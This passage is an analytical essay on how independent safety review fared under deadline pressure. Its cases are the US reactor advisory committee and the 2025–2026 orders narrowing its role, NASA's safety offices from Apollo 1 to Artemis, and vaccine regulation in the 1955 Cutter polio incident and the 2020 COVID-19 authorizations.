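The accident supports the committee's 1956 view that too little was known about this kind of reactor. It is weaker evidence that waiting would have prevented the meltdown, since years of experiments on other fast breeders might never have revealed a badly fastened plate in this one. It also shows that a safety measure can introduce a new hazard, so reviewers need to examine their own recommendations as carefully as the original design.

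In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave regulation of nuclear power to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a separate agency, whose work later passed to the Department of Energy. According to the NRC's *ACRS History*, the committee moved to the NRC intact. Its members now advised an agency that did not also have to promote nuclear power.

### The case that review had become too slow

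On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed several executive orders to speed up nuclear power. In *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, he argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without considering the downsides of such caution. Between 1954 and 1978, the government had authorized 133 reactors that companies later finished, but only two of those authorized since had entered commercial operation. He also argued that charging applicants by the hour gave the NRC little financial reason to hurry, and that failing to build a reactor can harm people's health if a more polluting power plant takes its place.

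The law requires a hearing on a construction permit even when nobody objects. The NRC's rules also made the presiding officer repeat parts of the staff's environmental review, with no obvious benefit to safety. The NRC removed that requirement in *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) and said that it could now hold hearings earlier, so that they need not delay a licence.

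But the drop from 133 reactors to two is weak evidence of how much of the delay came from safety review. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1970s, interest rates rose, construction costs ran far over budget, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made investors and the public more wary. Trump's order included no estimate of how much time the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards added. Without one, we cannot tell whether narrowing the committee's work would speed up licensing by months or days.

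The order set an 18-month limit for deciding whether a new reactor can be built and operated. It required the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". It also made facilitating nuclear power part of the NRC's mission, citing a 2024 law in which Congress told the agency not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. This gives the regulator some responsibility for promoting nuclear power again, though it doesn't undo the separation of 1974, since the NRC does not own or develop reactors.

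The demand for AI helped Trump to justify faster reactor approval, but it was not his main stated reason for reducing the committee's role. Among his orders, AI was most prominent in *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), where he cited the power needs of AI computing at military sites and national laboratories. He told the Department of Energy to approve private reactors at its sites to power AI infrastructure, and to set aside at least 20 metric tons of enriched uranium for such projects. In the order that cut back the committee, he mentioned AI only as an example of an energy-intensive industry, alongside quantum computing. His main arguments there were energy supply, economic growth and independence from geopolitical rivals.

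### The committee's narrower role

The committee had adopted the narrower focus by early 2026. According to its minutes, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards examined the application for the Long Mott plant for "unique, novel, and noteworthy" content. In November the NRC announced a rule to make this approach permanent. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. Unless the NRC receives significant objections, the rule will take effect 75 days after publication, in late January 2027 at the earliest.

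It makes sense for a small group of experts to concentrate on new problems. The law allows up to 15 members, and the transcript of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *737th Meeting* (2026) lists nine in attendance. But someone has to decide which problems are new before the experts have studied them. In 1965, for example, the strength of a pressure vessel might have looked routine, but the committee was concerned about it, partly because a large heat exchanger had failed during a test the year before.

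The committee still criticized the NRC's plans in public. In its letter on *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), it broadly supported the new rules and agreed that some old requirements had been too conservative. But it warned that the NRC was changing so much so quickly that the rules might contradict one another, and that removing detailed requirements could create new safety weaknesses.

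One of the committee's objections concerned a new way to classify reactor sites. A company would calculate the radiation dose at the site boundary, assuming that an earthquake or other disaster had disabled the plant's safety equipment. The NRC would use the result to help decide how strong the plant must be. The 1950 formula also ignored engineered protection, but its purpose was to keep people miles away. The committee pointed out that the new guidance was unclear about a sudden surge in the chain reaction that the control rods fail to stop. In some very small reactors, such a surge could do much more damage than a loss of cooling. A committee consultant had first raised the general problem of failed shutdowns in January 1969, so experience with old designs helped the members see a gap in the rules for new ones.

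Some of the discussion behind the letter took place in closed meetings with NRC staff over the previous six months. The letter is public, as Congress intended in 1957, but outsiders can't see which concerns the committee raised privately and then dropped.

Critics outside the NRC have focused on the combined effect of the changes. In a September 2026 letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the signatories counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations, as well as 71 guidance documents. They supported efficient regulation but questioned whether anyone had assessed how the changes together would affect safety and independent oversight. They were especially worried about a proposal to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. That requirement rests on the assumption that even small doses carry some risk. Trump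 called this assumption scientifically unsound in his order, though a National Academy of Sciences panel had supported it in 2006.

This reply is stronger than a general defense of the old system. A reviewer might reasonably accept a shorter hearing, a narrower advisory role, a higher dose limit or a faster deadline on its own, but together these changes could remove several chances to catch the same mistake.

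### The reactor pilot programme

The third order, the White House's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), created a way to build test reactors without an NRC licence. Trump told the Department of Energy to approve at least three reactors outside the national laboratories and aim to start a self-sustaining chain reaction in each by July 4, 2026, the country's 250th birthday. The legal argument was that the department could authorize these reactors itself because they were for research and would not sell electricity. The department opened the programme in June 2025 and, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Energy Dept Kicks Off Nuclear Reactor Pilot Program*, chose 11 projects.

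*Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) confirmed that the department met its deadline. The third reactor reached the goal on June 30, four days early (Department of Energy, 2026). A fourth, Aalo-X, followed early on July 4, the department announced two days later. Its developer, Aalo Atomics, had broken ground only eight months before. Three of the four reactors belonged to the pilot programme and the other to its successor. Trump had asked for a programme outside the laboratories, but at least three of the reactors ran at Idaho National Laboratory, the descendant of the remote testing station that the Atomic Energy Commission opened in 1949.

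All four were zero-power tests, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat. Such a test confirms the calculations about the core but shows little about whether the cooling works at full power, how the materials age, or what happens when equipment fails. There is also very little radioactive material to escape. Under the 1950 formula, a reactor producing one kilowatt of heat would need an exclusion radius of only 53 feet. The results are good evidence that the department can approve and supervise simple tests quickly, but they don't show that its faster review is good enough for a power plant.

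The department's position resembles that of the old Atomic Energy Commission. Under Trump's order, the Secretary of Energy was to give each applicant a team to help move the application along. The team was to include officials who could approve or oppose the application, and every member was to report directly to the Secretary, who was also responsible for meeting the July deadline. Such reviewers can find it difficult to recommend a delay even when they have all the technical skill they need.

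Their judgments may also matter after the tests end. Trump told the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the military had tested, and not to reopen risks that those agencies had already addressed. According to Newsroom America, the NRC finalized a rule on October 22, 2026 that lets companies use analyses and data from these test programmes in commercial licence applications.

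## Safety offices at NASA after the Apollo 1 fire

In 1961 President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, largely to beat the Soviet Union. In January 1967, three astronauts died in a fire while testing the first Apollo spacecraft meant to carry a crew. NASA then had less than three years to rebuild its safety review and land a man on the Moon by Kennedy's deadline.

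### Safety before the fire

Before the fire, NASA already had quality inspectors who checked contractors' work and a safety office at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter from a NASA history, notes that the center director's files for 1966 contain no written reports from that office, which presumably reported orally. In October 1966, a board of senior managers certified the spacecraft's design. The board's chairman, George Mueller, was also responsible for meeting the deadline as head of human spaceflight.

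American spacecraft carried pure oxygen instead of air. In space NASA kept it at 5 pounds per square inch, but for tests on the launch pad technicians raised it to 16.7, slightly above the pressure of the air outside. At that pressure the cabin held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of ordinary air, enough to make most materials burn violently.

NASA had plenty of warning about the danger of a cabin fire. In a 1964 survey for the agency, Emmanuel Roth advised against putting anything combustible in the cabin, because even supposedly flameproof materials would burn. The same year Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, wrote that the danger was especially great on the launch pad and that nobody knew how to fight a fire in pure oxygen. At least five oxygen fires broke out at American test sites between 1964 and 1966.

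The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) gives two reasons why these warnings changed nothing. NASA's earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had used pure oxygen without a fire, and officials believed they had removed everything that could start one. That belief affected two other decisions, which were sensible only if a fire could not start. Designers left out a fire extinguisher because its fumes might harm the crew, and they rejected a quick-opening hatch because it might open accidentally in space.

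In November 1967 James Webb, NASA's administrator, testified that some of the changes made after the fire used knowledge that NASA already had but could not have applied "without major change in the whole schedule". This is unusually direct evidence that the race had kept NASA from making known safety improvements.

Astronauts did have stop authority, since they could refuse to enter a spacecraft they considered unsafe. But Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the inquiry, said that none of them had seriously considered a fire. NASA took special precautions only for tests it classed as hazardous, such as those with fuel, explosives or high-pressure tanks. The January 1967 test used an unfueled rocket, so NASA did not class it as hazardous, and no emergency crews stood by.

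Thomas Baron, an inspector at North American, had complained about poor workmanship and broken rules. A NASA official interviewed him twice, but NASA left the company to investigate his complaints, and the company dismissed him that January. Investigators never identified what started the fire, but they thought an electrical fault was most likely, and they found poor workmanship in the wiring. Nobody can therefore be sure of the NASA history's claim that none of the faults Baron reported could have caused a disaster.

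### The fire and the inquiry

On the evening of January 27, 1967, Virgil "Gus" Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in the sealed cabin when they reported a fire. The cabin burst about 15 seconds later. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to open in normal conditions, and because it opened inward, the rising pressure held it shut. The men quickly lost consciousness and died from breathing toxic gases. Technicians got the hatch open after about five minutes, and firefighters arrived about four minutes after that. Two days later, a fire in an oxygen-filled Air Force test chamber in Texas killed two more men.

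NASA appointed the Apollo 204 Review Board, named for the mission's number. Six of its eight members worked for NASA, and some members of Congress objected to the lack of outsiders. The board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* nevertheless called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and blamed the organizations in charge for failing to recognize this. North American had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and engineers issued another 623 afterwards. Staff had also agreed orally to start the test without completing and signing a required list of conditions.

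Investigators closely reproduced the fire by burning a full-scale model of the cabin. NASA could have done this test before the accident. It therefore had the expertise and a way to measure the hazard, but no reviewer independent and curious enough to insist on the test.

The Senate committee also learned that NASA had sent a task force to North American in late 1965 because the company was behind schedule. Samuel Phillips, the Apollo programme's director, had written a harsh critique of the company's management, which NASA did not show to Congress. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it a month after the fire, NASA officials said they knew of no such report. NASA maintained that the problems Phillips found had not led to the fire, but hiding them had kept Congress from asking about them beforehand.

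### The changes

NASA replaced the hatch with one that opened outward in a few seconds. The agency had already planned a new hatch for later spacecraft, mainly to make spacewalks easier, so the fire only sped up that change. According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, engineers ran more than 3,000 tests on over 500 materials to find substitutes for nylon cloth. The Senate committee considered the strict new limits on combustible material the most important improvement.

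NASA took longer to change the cabin atmosphere. It at first intended to keep pure oxygen, but after a year and a half of tests it chose a mixture of 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen for the launch pad. Pure oxygen gradually replaced this mixture after launch. NASA also classified every test in pure oxygen as hazardous.

George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, set up a board to control design changes. It met every Friday to examine each proposal, and Low made all the final decisions. The board brought order to a spacecraft that engineers had been altering constantly, but it improved management without providing independent review.

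After the fire, NASA set up a flight safety office, separate from the flight program, to carry out independent reviews. It had branches at headquarters and the main centers, and safety officers now reported directly to the head of their center. NASA hired Jerome Lederer, who had founded the Flight Safety Foundation for aviation, to direct safety for human spaceflight. According to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2007), Lederer wanted engineers to design safety into a product from the start, and he rewarded people who admitted mistakes.

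NASA also bought review capacity, paying Boeing $73 million in one year to check how the parts of Apollo worked together. Boeing sent 771 people to Kennedy Space Center alone, and they found wrongly color-coded pipes that might have caused a disaster. But the quality of their work varied because Boeing had expanded quickly. Boeing also built the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, so it was partly checking its own work.

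In 1967 Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. Up to four of its maximum of nine members could come from NASA, which also supplied the staff. The law required the panel to review plans that NASA referred to it and to advise the administrator on hazards and safety standards, but like the reactor committee, it had no power to stop work.

The safety office at Kennedy had more power, because staff needed its approval for every change in test procedures. The astronauts also had an informal veto, since NASA had promised not to fly a crew until that crew was completely satisfied. But the programme's managers still decided whether to launch.

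Before the fire, NASA was about to fly astronauts in the old cabin, so the safety review that followed clearly changed decisions. But most of the credit belongs to the inquiry and the engineers, and it is hard to identify a decision that Lederer's office changed. No astronaut died on a later Apollo mission, but an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970 because ground tests had damaged its wiring and nobody had noticed.

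### What the pause cost

American Spacecraft's *The Apollo Spacecraft* records that crewed flights resumed on October 11, 1968. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon the following July. Mueller put the direct cost of the accident at $410 million, just under 2 percent of the programme's estimated total.

| Milestone | Plan before the fire | Actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crewed flight | February 1967 | October 1968 | 20 months |
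| First Saturn V flight | Early 1967 | November 1967 | About 7 to 10 months |
| Moon landing | Possibly by the end of 1968 | July 1969 | At least 6 months |

Other parts of Apollo were late besides the crewed spacecraft. In June 1967 engineers were still worried about the Saturn V's second stage, and the engine that had to lift astronauts off the Moon was unstable. The lunar module first flew in January 1968, without a crew. In December 1968 Apollo 8 orbited the Moon without a lunar module, partly because the first one built to carry a crew was not ready. If the crewed spacecraft had been the only thing holding up the landing, a 20-month delay would have moved the landing from the end of 1968 to August 1970.

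The pause therefore gave engineers time to catch up on work that might well have delayed the landing anyway. NASA was also lucky to be already building an improved version of the spacecraft, which could include the changes. The fire probably delayed the landing by months, though fewer than the full 20. Nobody can say how many, because the fire also led to changes in the lunar module.

NASA recovered some of the time by accepting other risks. Its November 1967 schedule included a third uncrewed test of the Saturn V. NASA put the Apollo 8 crew on that rocket instead, even though the second test had serious engine trouble.

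### The silent safety program

NASA's new safety organization did not last. The Moon race ended in 1969, the agency's budget shrank, and Lederer retired in 1972. The Space Shuttle began flying in 1981. After four test flights, NASA declared it operational and reduced its safety work, apparently because the agency expected flights to become routine.

On January 28, 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program" because no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. Nobody had invited safety staff to the teleconference on the eve of the launch, where engineers raised concerns about the cold,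 and none of them sat on the team that made key decisions during the countdown.

NASA's chief engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a headquarters staff of 20. One spent 25 percent of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10 percent. The Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, had cut its safety staff as the number of flights rose. An inspector told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he was the last of five ranking NASA inspectors and that the agency had only about 90 quality inspectors left. NASA replied that it had reduced inspections because it now had a prime contractor. The newspaper found no evidence that the cuts had caused the Challenger accident.

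Reporting lines had also weakened. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of Shuttle hardware. At Kennedy, most safety offices reported to the managers preparing the Shuttle for launch. A separate panel on crew safety met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 but effectively stopped work in 1980. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel continued, but there is no sign that it examined the booster joint.

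The safety staff missed a clear pattern. O-rings in this type of joint were damaged or leaked on only one of the first nine Shuttle flights, but on more than half of the next sixteen. Marshall's head of reliability and quality told the commission that if his staff had put the data together properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you". In 1983, Johnson Space Center's own safety director had proposed a change that ended the requirement to report such problems to the Shuttle's programme managers.

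The commission thought that an effective safety organization might have prevented the accident. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) agreed that NASA's safety programmes were "grossly inadequate" but put more blame on senior managers, who had known about the O-ring problems for years and kept flying. It also criticized Congress for encouraging an unrealistic schedule of 24 flights a year. Given the committee's evidence, better analysis alone would probably not have been enough. NASA also needed someone outside the programme who could insist that flights stop until engineers had fixed the joint.

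### Money from the projects under review

After Challenger, NASA set up a new safety office whose head reported directly to the administrator. But the safety organizations at NASA's centers still got their money largely from the projects they had to check. *Space Program Safety* (1990), an audit by the General Accounting Office, a watchdog for Congress, found that more than 90 percent of their budgets, or about $124 million, came from those projects and the headquarters offices that supervised them. The safety director at Johnson Space Center warned that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity".

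NASA refused to give the safety office control of the money, mainly because it thought project managers would then feel less responsible for safety. It also pointed out, fairly, that GAO had found no case where the existing arrangement had made the safety office less effective. But officials at Johnson had told the auditors that the space station project had significantly underfunded safety work and then refused to pay more. The GAO's *Space Program Safety* web page lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented.

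In February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because foam had damaged its wing during launch. Seven more astronauts died. The Shuttle programme had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over the previous decade. Investigators found that the safety staff still depended on the programme for money and lacked the independence and authority to challenge its managers. They recommended that headquarters control and fund Shuttle safety directly, much as GAO had proposed 13 years earlier.

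### The panel and the new Moon race

NASA is now trying to return astronauts to the Moon before China lands there and before President Trump leaves office in January 2029. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, still reviews NASA's plans. Space & Defense's *NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Releases 2025 Annual Report* describes the panel's concern that risks from staffing, contracts, budgets and technical authority are reinforcing one another.

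In October 2026, NASA's safety panel announced that it would formally recommend that NASA re-examine Artemis IV, the landing planned for 2028, according to Smith's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). The landers are new designs that must refuel in space, which nobody has done with the super-cold propellants they use. NASA requires only one uncrewed landing test, which does not have to include taking off and returning to lunar orbit. Panel member Charlie Precourt said that filling one lander would take 22 launches, while SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the number at six to eight.

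The panel praised NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, for having already changed the previous mission, Artemis III, from a landing to a docking rehearsal in Earth orbit. Isaacman can accept or reject the panel's advice on Artemis IV.

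## Vaccine safety review in 1955 and 2020

In 1955 the US government reorganized its vaccine regulator after a polio vaccine the regulator had licensed left more than 150 people paralyzed, including children. In 2020 that regulator's successors reviewed and authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines, whose serious side effects turned out to be rare. Both programmes were in a hurry because the diseases were killing or disabling people, so a delay could lead to more deaths as well as financial losses.

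Regulators had stop authority long before either programme. In 1901, 13 children in St. Louis died after doctors gave them diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus. In response, Congress required makers of vaccines and serums to hold a federal licence from the next year. During the debate, a health officer warned that inspecting only the finished products would not be enough to control them. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Commemorating 100 Years of Biologics Regulation* (2002) traces the responsible office through several name changes. In 1955 it was the Laboratory of Biologics Control, a small part of the National Institutes of Health. It moved to the FDA in 1972.

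### Licences within hours

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained all three types of the virus, killed with formaldehyde. In 1954 a charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, ran a trial with 1.8 million children, about half a million of whom received the vaccine. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), the manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's laboratory and the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control all had to test the vaccine before the trial could use it. Two of the first six lots failed the government's tests and two more failed the manufacturers' own, so the foundation's advisers delayed the trial by four weeks.

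The programme already used two methods that became famous in 2020. In August 1954 the foundation ordered up to 27 million doses to keep the manufacturers in production while statisticians analyzed the trial. From January 1955 the manufacturers sent samples and production records to the laboratory, which began its review before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

On April 12, 1955, Thomas Francis, who had led the analysis of the field trial, announced that the Salk polio vaccine worked. That same day, consultants met the chief of the federal Laboratory of Biologics Control and unanimously recommended licensing the vaccine, and six companies received licences. By the next day the laboratory had released 13 lots, four of them from Cutter Laboratories in California.

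The same-day licences were less reckless than they sound, because the review had started in January. A bigger problem was that the trial used vaccine only from Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, the two largest producers, so its success did not show that Cutter could make the vaccine safely. The triple testing also ended with the trial. In the first two weeks the laboratory released 40 lots, enough for about 10 million injections. It had tested about half of them for live virus in tissue culture and only a few in monkeys. For the rest it relied on the manufacturers' records, as it usually did with established products. The laboratory reportedly had only about ten scientists to oversee all the country's vaccines and serums.

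### How live virus passed the tests

In theory, formaldehyde kills the same fraction of the remaining virus in each hour of treatment. Suppose a fluid starts with 10 million live virus particles per cubic centimeter and the number falls tenfold each day. After 7 days there is one live particle per cubic centimeter, which a test can detect. After 13 days there is one per million cubic centimeters, too few for any practical test to find. Manufacturers therefore used the early measurements to predict how long to continue the treatment.

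The prediction fails if clumps or debris shield some of the virus, because the decline then slows and the extra days of treatment inactivate less virus. The Public Health Service found that tests "not infrequently" detected live virus after the treatment should have finished. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's history, lists the manufacturers' incomplete understanding of this process as one of several causes of the disaster.

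The safety tests were a poor backup because they sampled so little of each lot. If a lot of 100,000 one-cubic-centimeter doses has one live particle per 1,000 doses, about 100 children will receive live virus, but even a perfect test of 500 cubic centimeters would detect none about 61 percent of the time. Before the 1954 trial, the foundation's advisers had said that any remaining live virus was below what a practical test could measure, but a vaccine lot that meets that standard can still infect someone.

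The best warning that a company's process was unreliable was the number of lots it discarded for containing live virus. The laboratory did not see this number, because companies submitted records only for the lots they wanted to sell. If a company made ten lots and discarded four, the laboratory would see six clean records. The laboratory's own scientist Bernice Eddy had also seen a direct warning, when monkeys became paralyzed after injections of Cutter's vaccine, but this did not delay Cutter's licence.

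### The Cutter outbreak

On April 25 the Public Health Service learned of a paralyzed child in Chicago who had received Cutter's vaccine about a week earlier. Reports of five more cases came from California the next day. On April 27 the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company contacted all its distributors within an hour. By then about 400,000 people had received it.

Some vaccinated children would have caught polio anyway, so investigators compared the number of cases with the number expected from previous years. Among first- and second-graders who had received Cutter's vaccine, they found 35 cases and expected 5. For Eli Lilly's vaccine, they found 29 and expected 24. Paralysis also began in the injected limb in 43 of 55 Cutter cases, but in only 1 of 10 Lilly cases. Wyeth's vaccine had 11 cases against an expected 2, which was suspicious, but there were too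 few cases to be sure.

By October, Nathanson and Hall (1955), in *A Summary of Data on Cases of Poliomyelitis*, had linked 204 cases to Cutter's vaccine.

| Group | Cases | Paralyzed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people | 79 | 61 | 5 |
| Their families | 105 | 80 | 4 |
| Others in the community | 20 | 17 | 2 |
| Total | 204 | 158 | 11 |

More than half of the victims had never received the vaccine but caught the virus, directly or through others, from someone who had. Two production lots, which made up less than a third of the injections, accounted for 138 of the 168 cases that Nathanson and Hall could trace to a lot.

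Later totals differ somewhat. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* gives 260 cases, while *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives 164 people with severe paralysis and 10 deaths. That paper also estimates that at least 220,000 people were exposed to live virus, including 100,000 in the households of vaccinated children. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* describes the same 220,000 people as infected. Most people infected with polio have mild symptoms or none, so nobody could have counted the infections directly.

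### The suspension and the new division

On May 7, 1955, the Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccination, and scientists began inspecting the factories one by one. They cleared the first vaccine for use six days later. New rules announced on May 27 required larger and more uniform samples, and tests for live virus at two points in production, one after bottling. The old requirements had been only guidelines, although every company had accepted them.

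On June 9, six weeks after the first reports, the laboratory became a separate Division of Biologics Standards. It had belonged to a research institute with other priorities. By early July the division had sent a scientist to each of the six factories. The number of people overseeing vaccines reportedly grew from about 10 to about 150 within a year. The first figure probably counts only scientists, since a staff photograph from 1938 shows 20 people.

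The new rules slowed production sharply. In the six weeks after they took effect, regulators released about 1.8 million doses. Later in 1955, Time's *Cutter Verdict* reported that 6.5 million children had received the vaccine, instead of the planned 20 million. Some of the children who missed out presumably caught polio that summer. But the programme could not continue unless parents trusted the vaccine, and no killed polio vaccine caused a comparable outbreak in the United States afterwards.

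This is a clear case of an effective body being built quickly, but only after the harm had occurred. Before then, the laboratory had expert staff, access to samples and the power to refuse a licence. However, it had too few people to test every lot, and it had not asked for the records it needed.

### Running the steps in parallel

Developing a vaccine typically takes ten years or more, partly because companies wait for the results of one stage before paying for the next. The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to remove that wait. The health and defense departments ran it jointly and had committed about $13 billion by the end of the year, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit for Congress.

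In 2020, the government paid companies to build up production during the trials. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would lose the money and the company would throw the doses away, but no patient would be worse off. FDA staff also reviewed companies' data as it came in, so they had less to check at the end.

But overlapping the trials could put volunteers at risk. A vaccine normally goes through a small first trial for safety, a larger second trial and then a third trial with thousands of people. One company told GAO that it would usually study data from the second trial for six months before starting the third, but for COVID-19 it took three weeks. At least half of the six companies started human trials before finishing certain animal studies, and relied partly on earlier vaccines of the same design. All six still collected safety data from a small group before giving their vaccine to thousands.

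The final trials were larger than usual. Roll Call reported that Pfizer increased its planned number of participants from 30,000 to 44,000. Moderna recruited about 30,000 and Johnson & Johnson about 44,000. In each trial, roughly half the participants received the vaccine and half a placebo. The trials finished quickly because infection was so common that autumn. Pfizer's main analysis included 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Since the groups were almost equal in size, the vaccine had prevented about 95 percent of cases.

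During a trial, neither the participants nor the company's researchers know who received the vaccine. A data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside experts, can see who did and recommend stopping the trial if the vaccine seems to be doing harm. The National Institutes of Health set up one board for several of the COVID-19 vaccine trials, while Pfizer had its own. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial in October 2020 when a participant fell seriously ill, and resumed 11 days later after finding no clear cause. The shared board showed some independence in March 2021, when it objected that AstraZeneca had announced results from outdated data. Within days, AstraZeneca lowered its estimate of the vaccine's efficacy from 79 to 76 percent.

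### The two-month rule

By September 2020 the FDA was planning to tell companies how much evidence it needed for an emergency authorization, which allows the use of a product before full approval. The most important requirement was a median follow-up of at least two months, meaning that at least half of a trial's participants had to reach two months after their last dose. Krause and Gruber (2020), both senior vaccine officials at the FDA, explained the rule publicly in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Most serious vaccine reactions begin within about six weeks, so two months would cover the period of greatest concern. It would also show whether protection lasted beyond the first strong immune response.

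The FDA also wanted at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group. Without severe cases there, a trial could not show that the vaccine prevented severe illness or rule out that it made the illness worse.

The rule made an authorization before the presidential election on November 3 very unlikely. President Trump said in September that the White House might not approve the guidance, which was then delayed for weeks. According to two unnamed officials cited in GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020), the White House had reviewed the guidance without blocking it. The distinction made little difference to the FDA, because the delay left companies without a public standard during their trials.

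On October 6 the FDA published some of its advice in papers for an upcoming meeting of outside advisers. The formal guidance came out hours later, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). BioCentury's *Bourla, FDA leaders say two-month follow-up key to timing* (2020) reported Trump's complaint that the new rules would "make it more difficult for them" to get vaccines approved before the election. Publishing the advice made it hard for the White House to get a weaker standard quietly, much as the 1957 law had made it hard for the Atomic Energy Commission to ignore its reactor advisers in secret.

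The companies supported the FDA. On September 8 the heads of nine of them publicly pledged to seek approval only after a large trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (2020) describes similar support from the wider industry. Companies had a commercial reason for this support, since people who distrusted the review might refuse the vaccine. A common standard also removed the temptation to get ahead by applying with weaker data. A minimum standard for every team helps in the same way in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model.

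The rule probably delayed the first application by days or weeks. Pfizer had hoped for results in late October. After talks with the FDA, it dropped its earliest planned analysis, which would have needed only 32 cases, and it announced results on November 9. It applied on November 20, once it had two months of safety data. The 11 days between the results and the application are the clearest measure of the delay, though dropping the early analysis may have added more.

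### Open meetings

In 1955 the consultants gave their advice on the day of the results. In 2020 the FDA's outside advisers met in public, with the data available beforehand. At their October meeting, Sheldon Toubman, the consumer representative, asked whether two months was "a little short", since the World Health Organization recommended three. According to RAPS's *FDA's COVID-19 vaccine adcomm raises questions*, he also worried that most trials counted COVID-19 cases of any severity, so they might mainly show that a vaccine prevented mild illness.

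The advisers voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, for Pfizer's vaccine on December 10, and the FDA authorized it the next day. Newspapers reported that the White House chief of staff had told FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn to authorize it that day or resign. Hahn disputed this. If the threat was real, it changed the timing by hours, since the advisers had already voted.

The advisers' votes had more effect in September 2021. Before the FDA had finished its review, the Biden administration had announced that it would offer boosters to all adults from September 20. The advisers voted 16 to 2 against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over, and supported them only for older people and those at high risk. The FDA followed this advice rather than the administration's plan until November. Krause and Gruber, who had defended the two-month rule under Trump, announced that summer that they would leave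 the FDA. They then argued publicly that most people did not yet need a booster.

### Harms found after authorization

The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System since 1990. It collects reports of illnesses after vaccination (FDA 2006). These reports can reveal an unusual pattern, but they cannot show by themselves that a vaccine caused it, because people also fall ill by coincidence. Investigators then use the medical records of millions of patients to compare vaccinated people with others, or with themselves at other times. The CDC also sent vaccinated people health questions by phone.

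The first rare harm, a severe allergic reaction called anaphylaxis, appeared within weeks. By January 2021 the reporting system had recorded 11.1 cases per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. More than 70 percent of the cases began within 15 minutes of the injection, so clinics could treat most of them on site by having people stay for a short time.

On April 13, 2021, the FDA and CDC recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. After more than 6.8 million doses, six women aged 18 to 48 had developed blood clots in the brain together with a low platelet count. Six cases were enough because this combination is extremely unusual and European doctors had already seen it after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which had a similar design. The pause gave officials time to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, might make these patients worse.

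By the time the pause ended ten days later, the agencies had confirmed 15 cases and three deaths after nearly 8 million doses. The rate was about 2 per million overall and 7 per million among women under 50. The agencies allowed use to resume with a warning, and the FDA restricted the vaccine a year later, when it knew of 60 cases and nine deaths. The participant whose illness had paused the trial in 2020 had also had clots in the brain, so investigators had probably seen the first case but could not recognize the pattern.

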